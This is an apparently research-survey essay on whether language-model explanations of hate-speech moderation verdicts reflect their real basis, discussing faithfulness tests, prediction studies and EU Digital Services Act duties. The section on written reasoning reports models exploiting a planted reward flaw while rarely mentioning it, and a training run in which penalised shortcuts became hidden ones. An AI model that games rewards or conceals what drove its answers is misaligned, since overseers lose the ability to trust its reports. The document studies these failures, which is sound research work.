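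One Chinese post calls a group trash, uses a slur for them and tells them to get out of the city. When Llama explained its verdict in Chinese, it cited the slur, and masking the cited words changed the verdict from hate speech to merely offensive. When it explained the verdict in English, it left out the slur and cited the general hostility, and masking those words did not change the verdict. An English-speaking auditor would have read a sensible explanation that omitted the word the verdict probably depended on.

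With English explanations, the cited words alone reproduced the verdict more often. This is a rise in sufficiency, which researchers normally count as an improvement. Banerjee and colleagues argue that when sufficiency rises and comprehensiveness falls, the cited words have become a neat summary that could support the verdict but isn't what the model needed to reach it. That interpretation is reasonable, but the explanations still improved on one standard measure and got worse on the other.

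They also conclude that for hate speech, English explanations cite words that overlap less with those people highlight. Their averages don't support this, since the overlap rose in four of the eight comparisons and fell in the other four. The "native" posts were machine translations of mostly American ones, so slang and slurs may already have lost some of their force. Posts originally written in Hindi or Bengali could show a larger effect.

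### Edits that models propose themselves

The other tests of models' explanations did not involve moderation. In 2025, Mayne and colleagues measured how well seven models could edit descriptions of people, houses and patients to reverse their own predictions of income, price or heart disease.

On the income data, 97% of the edits worked when the models could change as much as they liked, but only 36% worked when the models had to make the smallest successful change. Without this restriction, OpenAI's o3 always changed its prediction, but it overshot the nearest successful edit by 16% to 50% of the full range of the data. With the restriction, it succeeded only about 40% of the time. Across all models and datasets, the edit was the smallest possible in 3% of cases without the restriction and 15% with it.

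Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one Llama model, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording, so random variation in the models' answers was not the main cause of the failures. More capable models did no better than weaker ones.

In September 2026, Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models were much better at editing a text so that their own verdict on it would change. They tested ten models, from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and logical-inference problems. Each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of successful edits.

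The two studies probably reached different results because they used different tasks. A model that classifies a film review as negative can replace "terrible" with "great", and this will probably change its classification. With income, the edit has to reflect roughly the age and level of education at which the model's prediction changes. Moderation includes both kinds of problem. A model that flagged a post for a slur should easily find an edit that reverses its decision, but a veiled insinuation may have no single word to replace, and the model would have to estimate how much of the hint it could leave in.

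Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the models to name the key evidence for their verdict before editing the text. This made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence that human annotators had marked, but fewer of them changed the verdict, so the explanations looked more human but were less faithful. Across models, however, larger ones changed their verdicts more often and also edited more of the evidence that people considered important. Similarity to human-marked evidence may therefore be useful for comparing how well different models explain themselves, but a poor guide to whether a new prompt has improved a given model's explanations.

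### Predicting a model from its explanations

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from prediction tests. In 2026, Mayne and colleagues studied 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. These models judged cases about health, business and moral dilemmas and explained their verdicts. Five other models predicted the first group's verdicts on 7,000 similar cases. None of the cases involved moderation.

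The explanations improved prediction for all 18 models. Accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, which is 11% to 37% of the largest gain possible. In all five model families, a model's own explanation helped slightly more than another model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 points on the normalised scale.

Results varied widely around this average, depending on the subject. Explanations achieved 43% of the possible gain on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Judging hate speech is probably more like resolving a moral dilemma than diagnosing diabetes from blood sugar. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A moderation model could similarly state a neutral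 rule but apply it differently depending on which group a post attacks.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors, with rates of about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the leading models. Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that models were hiding social bias and mostly found none. In the income task, for instance, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race or sex did. The models seem to have had the most trouble describing how they used the relevant facts.

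Hong and Roth's test with people also did not involve content moderation. The 28 participants used GPT-4's answer to one general-knowledge question to predict its answer to a second.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Mean confidence, 1–5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

With the explanations, people made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a gain of about 2 percentage points. If the two sets of predictions are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the gain could easily be chance. People's confidence rose far more than their accuracy, and they felt that they understood the model much better than before.

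The participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the second question. When the second question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, participants had to guess. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the new question. An explanation of a removal that states a rule and the part of the post that broke it would at least give readers a criterion to apply, but researchers would still need to check whether the model applies the same one.

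When language models made the predictions in Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger predictor and 30 for a weaker one. The models judged many more items than the people did, so the human and model results are not strictly comparable. Still, the results suggest that an automated auditor may benefit more from an explanation than a human reader does, and that the gains for model predictors in the 18-model study should not be used to predict gains for people.

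### What written reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning, like an explanation written afterwards, can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's formatting code. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

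Researchers trained a model in settings with a planted flaw that let it earn a high score for wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. These tests did not involve moderation, and the models are from early 2025.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less open. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run, also not about moderation, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the run by the written reasoning would have overestimated how much the model's behaviour had improved.

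Suppose a moderation team notices that a model's explanations sometimes cite a writer's dialect, and penalises every explanation that does. The model might stop basing its verdicts on dialect, or it might only stop mentioning it. The team couldn't tell which from the new explanations, and would have to test the verdicts.

### Rewarding accurate disclosure

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or a hint into questions about logic and everyday situations, and checked whether it changed the model's answer. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model may answer that Jordan wants to take credit. During training, the model was rewarded for mentioning the insertion in its explanation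 if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not.

The score is the correlation between whether an insertion mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it. A score of 1 means the explanations mentioned exactly the insertions that mattered, and 0 means no relation. Two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama and Qwen, started close to 0. After training with inserted words, Llama reached 0.54 and Qwen 0.40. If half the insertions mattered and the explanations mentioned half of all insertions, the share of insertions correctly mentioned or omitted is (1 + score) ÷ 2, which is about 77% for Llama and 70% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing.

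The paper's highest scores in training-like conditions, 0.66 and 0.61, are for hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The paper prints the same two figures for a different training method, so one pair may be a copying error.

That other method trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became fairly good at this for inserted words, with scores of about 0.54 and 0.55, but their explanations still did not mention the insertions. A model can therefore have usable information about what influenced it without including that information in its explanation. This is encouraging for platforms because reward training led models to disclose some of it.

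The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly to new kinds of influence. After training with inserted words, Llama scored only 0.18 on hints, and Qwen showed no transfer to them. A model trained to admit that a moderator's opinion had influenced it might still not mention that dialect had. Before training, Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered, and they did not update the labels as the model changed. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model's answers moving towards the old labels.

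The trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. Cheah and colleagues point out that shorter explanations could omit context people need for oversight. They did not ask readers to rate the explanations, so it is unknown whether the training made them clearer or vaguer.

### How long models reason about moderation

The length of a model's reasoning can be informative even if its content is incomplete. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) tested this on content moderation by showing 1,854 people and six reasoning models pairs of invented social media posts and asking them to choose which was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. The posts varied in the slur they used, their topic, the writer's apparent race and gender, and the replies and likes they received.

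When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took about 31% longer to decide, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more reasoning. For single pairs, the correlation between people's time and a model's reasoning length was 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation was 0.85 to 0.93. Reasoning length is therefore a good indicator of which kinds of cases people find hard, but it only weakly indicates how hard they find a particular case.

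How much a model reasons could still help a platform decide what to send to human moderators. A model made the same choice as the person on 75% to 95% of the fifth of pairs where it reasoned least, but on only 51% to 63% of the fifth where it reasoned most. Guessing would give about 50%. Only one person judged each pair, so the disagreements don't show whether the model or the person was wrong.

Davidson also had three raters code 200 summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. The summaries mentioned the topic in 95% of cases when the slurs did not differ between posts, compared with 78% when they did. They also mentioned replies and likes more often when the slurs did not differ. In one case, Gemini chose to flag a post with 26 likes over one with 2, on the grounds that "Higher engagement equals higher potential harm".

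This is consistent with a model that uses secondary facts in close cases, but Davidson stresses that the study can't test faithfulness directly. The raters also read summaries, not the full reasoning, so an omission could have come from the model or from the summary. The design has most of what a faithfulness test would need, since the number of likes was random. A researcher could take the pairs for which Gemini cited likes, swap the two numbers and see whether its choice changed. If it kept choosing the same post, likes were not the deciding factor.

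### Whether the clearest explanations are the most faithful

None of these studies had readers rate explanations for clarity and then tested the same explanations for faithfulness. Banerjee and colleagues came fairly close by having bilingual raters score how convincing a sample of explanations was. The scores correlated at 0.67 with the overlap between the words the model cited and the words people had marked. But a convincing explanation is not necessarily clear, and the researchers did not report how the ratings related to faithfulness.

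Clearer explanations could plausibly be either more or less faithful. An explanation that gives one definite reason is easy to follow, and it may come most often from cases in which one feature decided the verdict. But a model can also make an explanation clearer by leaving out minor influences, doubts and anything awkward, some of which may have affected the verdict.

To test whether clearer explanations are more faithful, researchers would have to compare explanations by the same model, under the same prompt, on posts of similar difficulty. Comparing different models would not settle the question, because a stronger model may both write more clearly and describe its behaviour more accurately, just as the larger models in the study by Kalyvas and colleagues did better on both of their measures. Readers would rate each explanation for clarity. The researchers would then remove the stated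 reason from the post, alter features that the explanation had not mentioned, and collect new verdicts from the model.

The choice of faithfulness test would affect the results. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) ranked models' explanations by two measures of faithfulness, on tasks other than moderation, and found that such measures can differ substantially in which explanations they rank best. A study of clarity should therefore use several faithfulness tests and report each one separately.

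Such a study would need a few hundred posts. If clarity and faithfulness could both be measured perfectly, about 190 posts would give it an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between them. But clarity ratings are noisy. If their reliability were 0.62, roughly that of the mean of three research assistants' ratings in the 2022 study of implicit hate speech, the study would need about 310 posts. Noise in the faithfulness tests would raise the number further, since a model's verdict on an edited post can vary between attempts.

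## Whether a moderation explanation must state the real basis of the decision

Suppose a platform uses the hypothetical model B, whose verdicts depend mostly on dialect, and it removes the post "Them newcomers ain't never heard of a bin". The post breaks the rule against demeaning migrants because it implies that newcomers as a group are dirty. Telling the writer this would explain why the post breaks the rule, but not why the system removed it. The verdict depended on the dialect, and model B would have left the same insult up in standard English.

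An explanation can give a justification, meaning reasons that would make the verdict right under the rules whether or not they produced it, or it can give the basis, meaning what actually led the model to its verdict. If a police officer stops speeding drivers only when they belong to one ethnic group, the officer has a justification for every ticket, but the drivers still have a serious complaint that no single ticket reveals.

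A notice can also state the real basis for a removal without justifying it, as might happen if it cited the word "ain't". A platform clearly owes the user a justification, but it is harder to say whether it also owes them the real basis.

### The case for justification alone

Tao Huang, a legal scholar in Hong Kong (not the Huang of the ChatGPT comparisons), argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) that research on language-model moderation focuses too much on accuracy. He thinks legitimacy matters more, meaning whether a platform can justify its power over what people post and whether users can accept how it uses that power.

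Accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer, and people often disagree about what that is in hard cases. The facts may depend on context, the rule may be vague, two rules may conflict, or a rule's wording may defeat its purpose. In one of his examples, "William is such a Cheesehead", an American may see a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may recognise a wartime slur. By his count, the US Supreme Court decided 43 free-speech cases in 20 years, and 26 of them had dissenting opinions. If judges disagree that often, a platform can't expect users to accept a contested removal just because it is "correct", but it can give them reasons to examine and a chance to respond.

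Tao Huang judges the quality of such reasons by how they deal with the facts, the rules, the context and the user's concerns, which doesn't require knowing what happened inside a model. Similarly, a judge defends a result publicly in a written judgment, and an appeal court usually examines that reasoning, not the judge's private thoughts. The writer of the bin post can dispute the claim that the post demeans newcomers, perhaps by arguing that it was a joke about one street, but nobody could argue with a list of a model's internal weights in this way. Most of the AI researchers whom Di Bonaventura and colleagues surveyed also wanted explanations to be coherent with human reasoning.

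Tao Huang proposes a workflow in which human moderators decide the hard cases and can then have a language model write the explanation for the user. The model is given the decision but not the moderator's reasoning, so its explanation can only be a justification. Huang considers this acceptable if the reasons are good.

His evidence that models write good reasons is weaker than his argument. He cites the GPT-3 survey by Wang and colleagues to support the claim that the model's explanations are fluent, persuasive and sound. But for normal tweets, the respondents preferred the argument for the wrong verdict, so high ratings can't show that an explanation justifies a verdict. He partly accepts this, writing that convincing but misleading explanations do not count as valid justification.

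If the notice reads "We removed this post because it implies that newcomers are dirty", it makes a claim about the decision as well as the post, and the claim about the decision is false when model B made it. A platform that can offer only a justification should instead write "This post breaks the rule because it implies that newcomers are dirty", which is a claim only about the post, although many users will probably take the two to mean the same thing.

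### What a justification leaves out

Suppose the writer accepts the explanation, takes out the insult and posts "Them newcomers ain't never missed a bin day". Model B removes that too, so following the explanation did not help. If the writer appealed the first removal, they would probably argue about whether the joke was demeaning, although unequal treatment of dialect would be the better complaint.

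An auditor looking for bias would have a similar problem, since each of model B's explanations could be a sound reason for removing the post. The auditor could see the bias only by comparing the removed posts with similar insults that the model had left up.

Users also read removal notices to learn what they may post next. They learn the written rule from the justification, but the model may be applying a different one. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bending the Rules* that AI moderators work through "rules by the millions", vast networks of tiny rules that escape ordinary regulatory oversight. If so, a notice that quotes the policy may be a poor guide to what the model will remove.

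The same idea is a reason not to demand a complete explanation, since no notice could list millions of tiny rules and a user couldn't use the list. It is more realistic to require that the stated reason made a difference to the verdict, which counterfactual tests can check, and that the platform not leave out a deciding factor it knows about.

Auditors and appeal bodies can run such tests themselves, so they don't need the notice to state the basis of the decision. The user usually can't, and has to rely on the notice alone when deciding whether to appeal.

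### What Article 17 requires

The EU's Digital Services Act is a useful test of how far a legal duty to explain a moderation decision requires stating its real basis. Under Article 17, a service that hosts users' content must give them a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it restricts a post as illegal or as contrary to its terms. The wording in the table comes from the Council of the European Union's copy of the Act.

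| Part of Article 17 | Wording | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| 3(b) | "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision" | Faithfulness, at least on a literal reading |
| 3(c) | "information on the use made of automated means in taking the decision" | Faithfulness about whether and how the platform used automation |
| 3(e) | the contractual ground relied on, and why the content "is considered to be incompatible with that ground" | Mostly justification |
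| 3(f) | "clear and user-friendly information on the possibilities for redress" | Clarity |
| 4 | "clear and easily comprehensible and as precise and specific as reasonably possible" | Clarity and detail |

Point 3(d) makes the same demand as 3(e) for content that the platform considers illegal.

The phrase "relied on in taking the decision" seems to refer to what actually happened. On that reading, a notice that mentions only the insult misstates the facts behind model B's verdict, however clear it is. But lawyers also use "relying on" a ground to mean invoking it. Also, the examples in 3(b) are procedural, such as whether the decision followed a user's report or the platform's own investigation. *Principles of the Digital Services Act* (Husovec, 2024) gives the same example in its list of a statement's minimum contents. On this narrower reading, a platform could comply without knowing which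 words had influenced its model.

Point 3(c) requires a platform to be truthful about its use of automation, but the platform could probably comply with little detail. "An automated system detected and removed your post" would be accurate for model B and would not mention dialect. As Husovec points out, Article 17 does not prevent an automated system from issuing the statement, so a platform may have a language model write it.

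Paragraph 4 is mainly about clarity. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) object that "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" comes with no benchmark, which leaves platforms to decide how much detail is enough. But the paragraph also requires that the information reasonably allow the user to make effective use of appeals and other redress. Husovec similarly notes that people who report content can appeal only if they know the grounds. If the writer of the bin post needs to know about the dialect to appeal effectively, paragraph 4 supports disclosing it even if 3(b) does not. This argument rests on the paragraph's wording and is not settled law.

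The appeal depends largely on whether the removal was justified. Article 20 requires a platform to reverse a removal if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to conclude that the post was neither illegal nor against the terms. The bin post does break the rule, so its writer could lose even after proving that dialect had triggered the removal. The writer's best argument would be that Article 20 also requires platforms to handle complaints in a non-discriminatory and non-arbitrary way.

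Article 15 has a similar gap. It requires yearly reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Model B's removal of the bin post would count as correct in those figures. The bias would show up only if the platform broke down its errors by dialect, and then as missed violations in standard English and wrongful removals of harmless dialect posts.

### What platforms file

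Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database, which doesn't contain the posts. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023 and found that 99.8% cited the platform's own terms, not the law.

Ranucci and colleagues treat that figure as evidence of catch-all reporting, but it comes from a field with only two options, illegal content and content incompatible with the terms. A platform can choose the second and still name a precise rule elsewhere in the statement. Other results from the same study are better evidence of vagueness. *LLMs to the Rescue* (Aspromonte, Ferraris and colleagues, 2024) summarises them: 99.9% of the statements that cited the terms gave no link to them, and the stated facts were generally too imprecise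 for users to identify what in their post had broken a rule.

TikTok's statements are highly repetitive. Esser and Spanakis (2025), in *Linking Transparency and Accountability*, collected about 1.2 billion of them and found that a single explanation, about harassment and trolling, made up more than 36%, or over 430 million decisions. The ten most common explanations covered more than 85%. An explanation shared by so many decisions can name the kind of rule that was broken, but it can't identify what in any one post broke it.

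Esser and Spanakis also had legal research assistants rate 100 statements and match each to the most relevant of 124 passages from TikTok's policies. Two people assessed each statement, and their agreement was low, with an average kappa of 0.243, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One reason was that a vague statement could match several passages. An ordinary user is unlikely to find it easier to work out which rule they broke.

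In 98% of their assessments, the assistants found no clear information about redress. This probably reflects the database more than TikTok's notices, because the database's format has no field for redress, as Kaushal and colleagues had already pointed out. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that a user's notice can include the route of appeal even when the public record of the same decision does not. Users may also have received more specific reasons than the database contains, so these studies can't establish how good the notices are.

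The database's design may also encourage vagueness. One of its 17 categories of violation is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci and colleagues point out that some of this category's subcategories, such as age restrictions, overlap with other categories, such as the protection of minors. Anything a platform's terms prohibit fits the "other" category, so the platform can often choose it truthfully instead of a more specific one.

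Some statements may also be unfaithful, which is a different problem from vagueness. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compared the database with platforms' own transparency reports. X reported no automated actions in the database, although its reports indicated some automation. Facebook and Instagram recorded no fully automated actions in the database, although their reports described extensive use of fully automated moderation. Unless the platforms used different definitions in the database and the reports, one of the two accounts must be wrong. "Not automated" is clear, and someone reading a single statement would have no reason to doubt it.

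The comparison has the same limit as consistency tests on language models. Both accounts come from the platform, so they could agree and still be false. Tessa and colleagues therefore also propose checking the statements against the platform's underlying data. The statements alone are not enough for that check. *Record Sufficiency* examined whether the database format preserves what is needed to re-derive a decision and found no field for that information.

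A language model can make these statements more informative, but it can't recover the real basis of a decision from them. Aspromonte and colleagues built a system using 7,000 statements from Booking.com, LinkedIn and Reddit. It retrieves the relevant parts of the platform's terms, and a model then explains the rule and gives examples of what would break it. A user who remembers their post may find this helpful. But the model isn't given the post, and Aspromonte and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain why the platform considered that post a problem.

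More detail could make a notice less faithful to the real basis of the decision. A vague template makes few claims that could be false, while a fluent paragraph about the user's tone, target and intent makes several. If a model adds that paragraph after another system has made the decision, the notice may justify the decision better but describe its basis less accurately.

### Whether people do any better

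A platform could reply that human moderators don't know their real reasons either. The classic evidence is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair nearly four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them.

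Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only read about a situation often guessed the same causes that participants reported for their own behaviour. They concluded that people often infer a plausible reason from shared beliefs about causes instead of observing the real one. Language models may do something similar, since Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that explanations from another model were almost as useful for predicting a model's answers as the model's own explanations.

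A moderator could therefore remove the bin post because they dislike its dialect, yet sincerely cite the insult as the reason. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people tend to be right about their reasons when the real cause is noticeable and seems plausible. If so, a moderator should be fairly reliable when explaining the removal of a post with an open slur, and less reliable about whether grammar influenced a decision.

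Models' explanations often omit things that changed their answers, but this does not show that they are less faithful than moderators' explanations. To compare them, researchers would have to give moderators and models the same posts, vary the same features and see which features each mentions.

The studies in which readers rated clarity can't show whether an explanation must state the real basis of a decision, because most of the human-written texts were not accounts of anyone's decision. The annotators who wrote the implied statements in Latent Hatred didn't reach the verdicts themselves. "Non-white people are enemies" may be a bad interpretation of the Identity Evropa tweet, but it can't misreport the annotator's reasons for a verdict.

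HateXplain comes closer to self-report, since many annotators highlighted words in posts they had labelled themselves. But they marked words that could justify the label and were not trying to reconstruct what had influenced them. Human highlights are therefore a reasonable standard for whether a model points to relevant words, but a poor one for whether its explanation gives the real reasons for its decision.

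ChatGPT's higher clarity ratings therefore concern how well a text interprets a tweet for a reader. They are not evidence that models disclose their reasons more or less than people do.

### Why ask more of a model

If people misreport their reasons too, requiring only models to state the real basis of their decisions is a double standard that needs defending. The best defence is that a model repeats the same hidden basis on a huge scale. A model biased against a dialect could affect every post in that dialect on a platform, while a biased moderator affects only the posts they see. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, studied 439 million statements that eight platforms filed in four months. Automated systems enforced the vast majority of the decisions, and platforms applied 99% of all decisions uniformly across the EU and the wider European Economic Area.

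Repetition also makes mistakes harder to correct on appeal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one moderator in ten removes harmless posts because of their dialect, and that the platform assigns each case and each appeal to a moderator at random. The chance that such a post is removed and stays down after an appeal is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

If the same biased model decides both the case and the appeal, the appeal will repeat any error the bias caused. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act guards against this by requiring qualified staff to supervise appeals. That protection is weaker if the staff read the model's explanation before they read the post.

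The calculation assumes that moderators' biases are independent, but moderators follow the same guidelines and may share the same prejudices. If nine in ten had this bias, 81% of the harmless posts would stay down after an appeal, and a model trained on those moderators' decisions could learn the bias too. The argument from repetition therefore applies to any system that makes the same mistake many times, including a large team of people, although a single model is the extreme case.

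A model is also easier to test than a human moderator. An auditor can submit the bin post in dialect and in standard English hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation. A moderator would remember the first version and soon guess the purpose of the test. This is a reason to require platforms to test their models, but not to trust a model's own account of its reasons.

A platform could then give the user a justification, worded as a claim about the post, and keep the test results for auditors and appeal bodies. But if the tests show that dialect decided the case, the platform can no longer treat a notice that mentions only the insult as an innocent simplification, because the notice leaves out something the platform knows and the user needs for an appeal.
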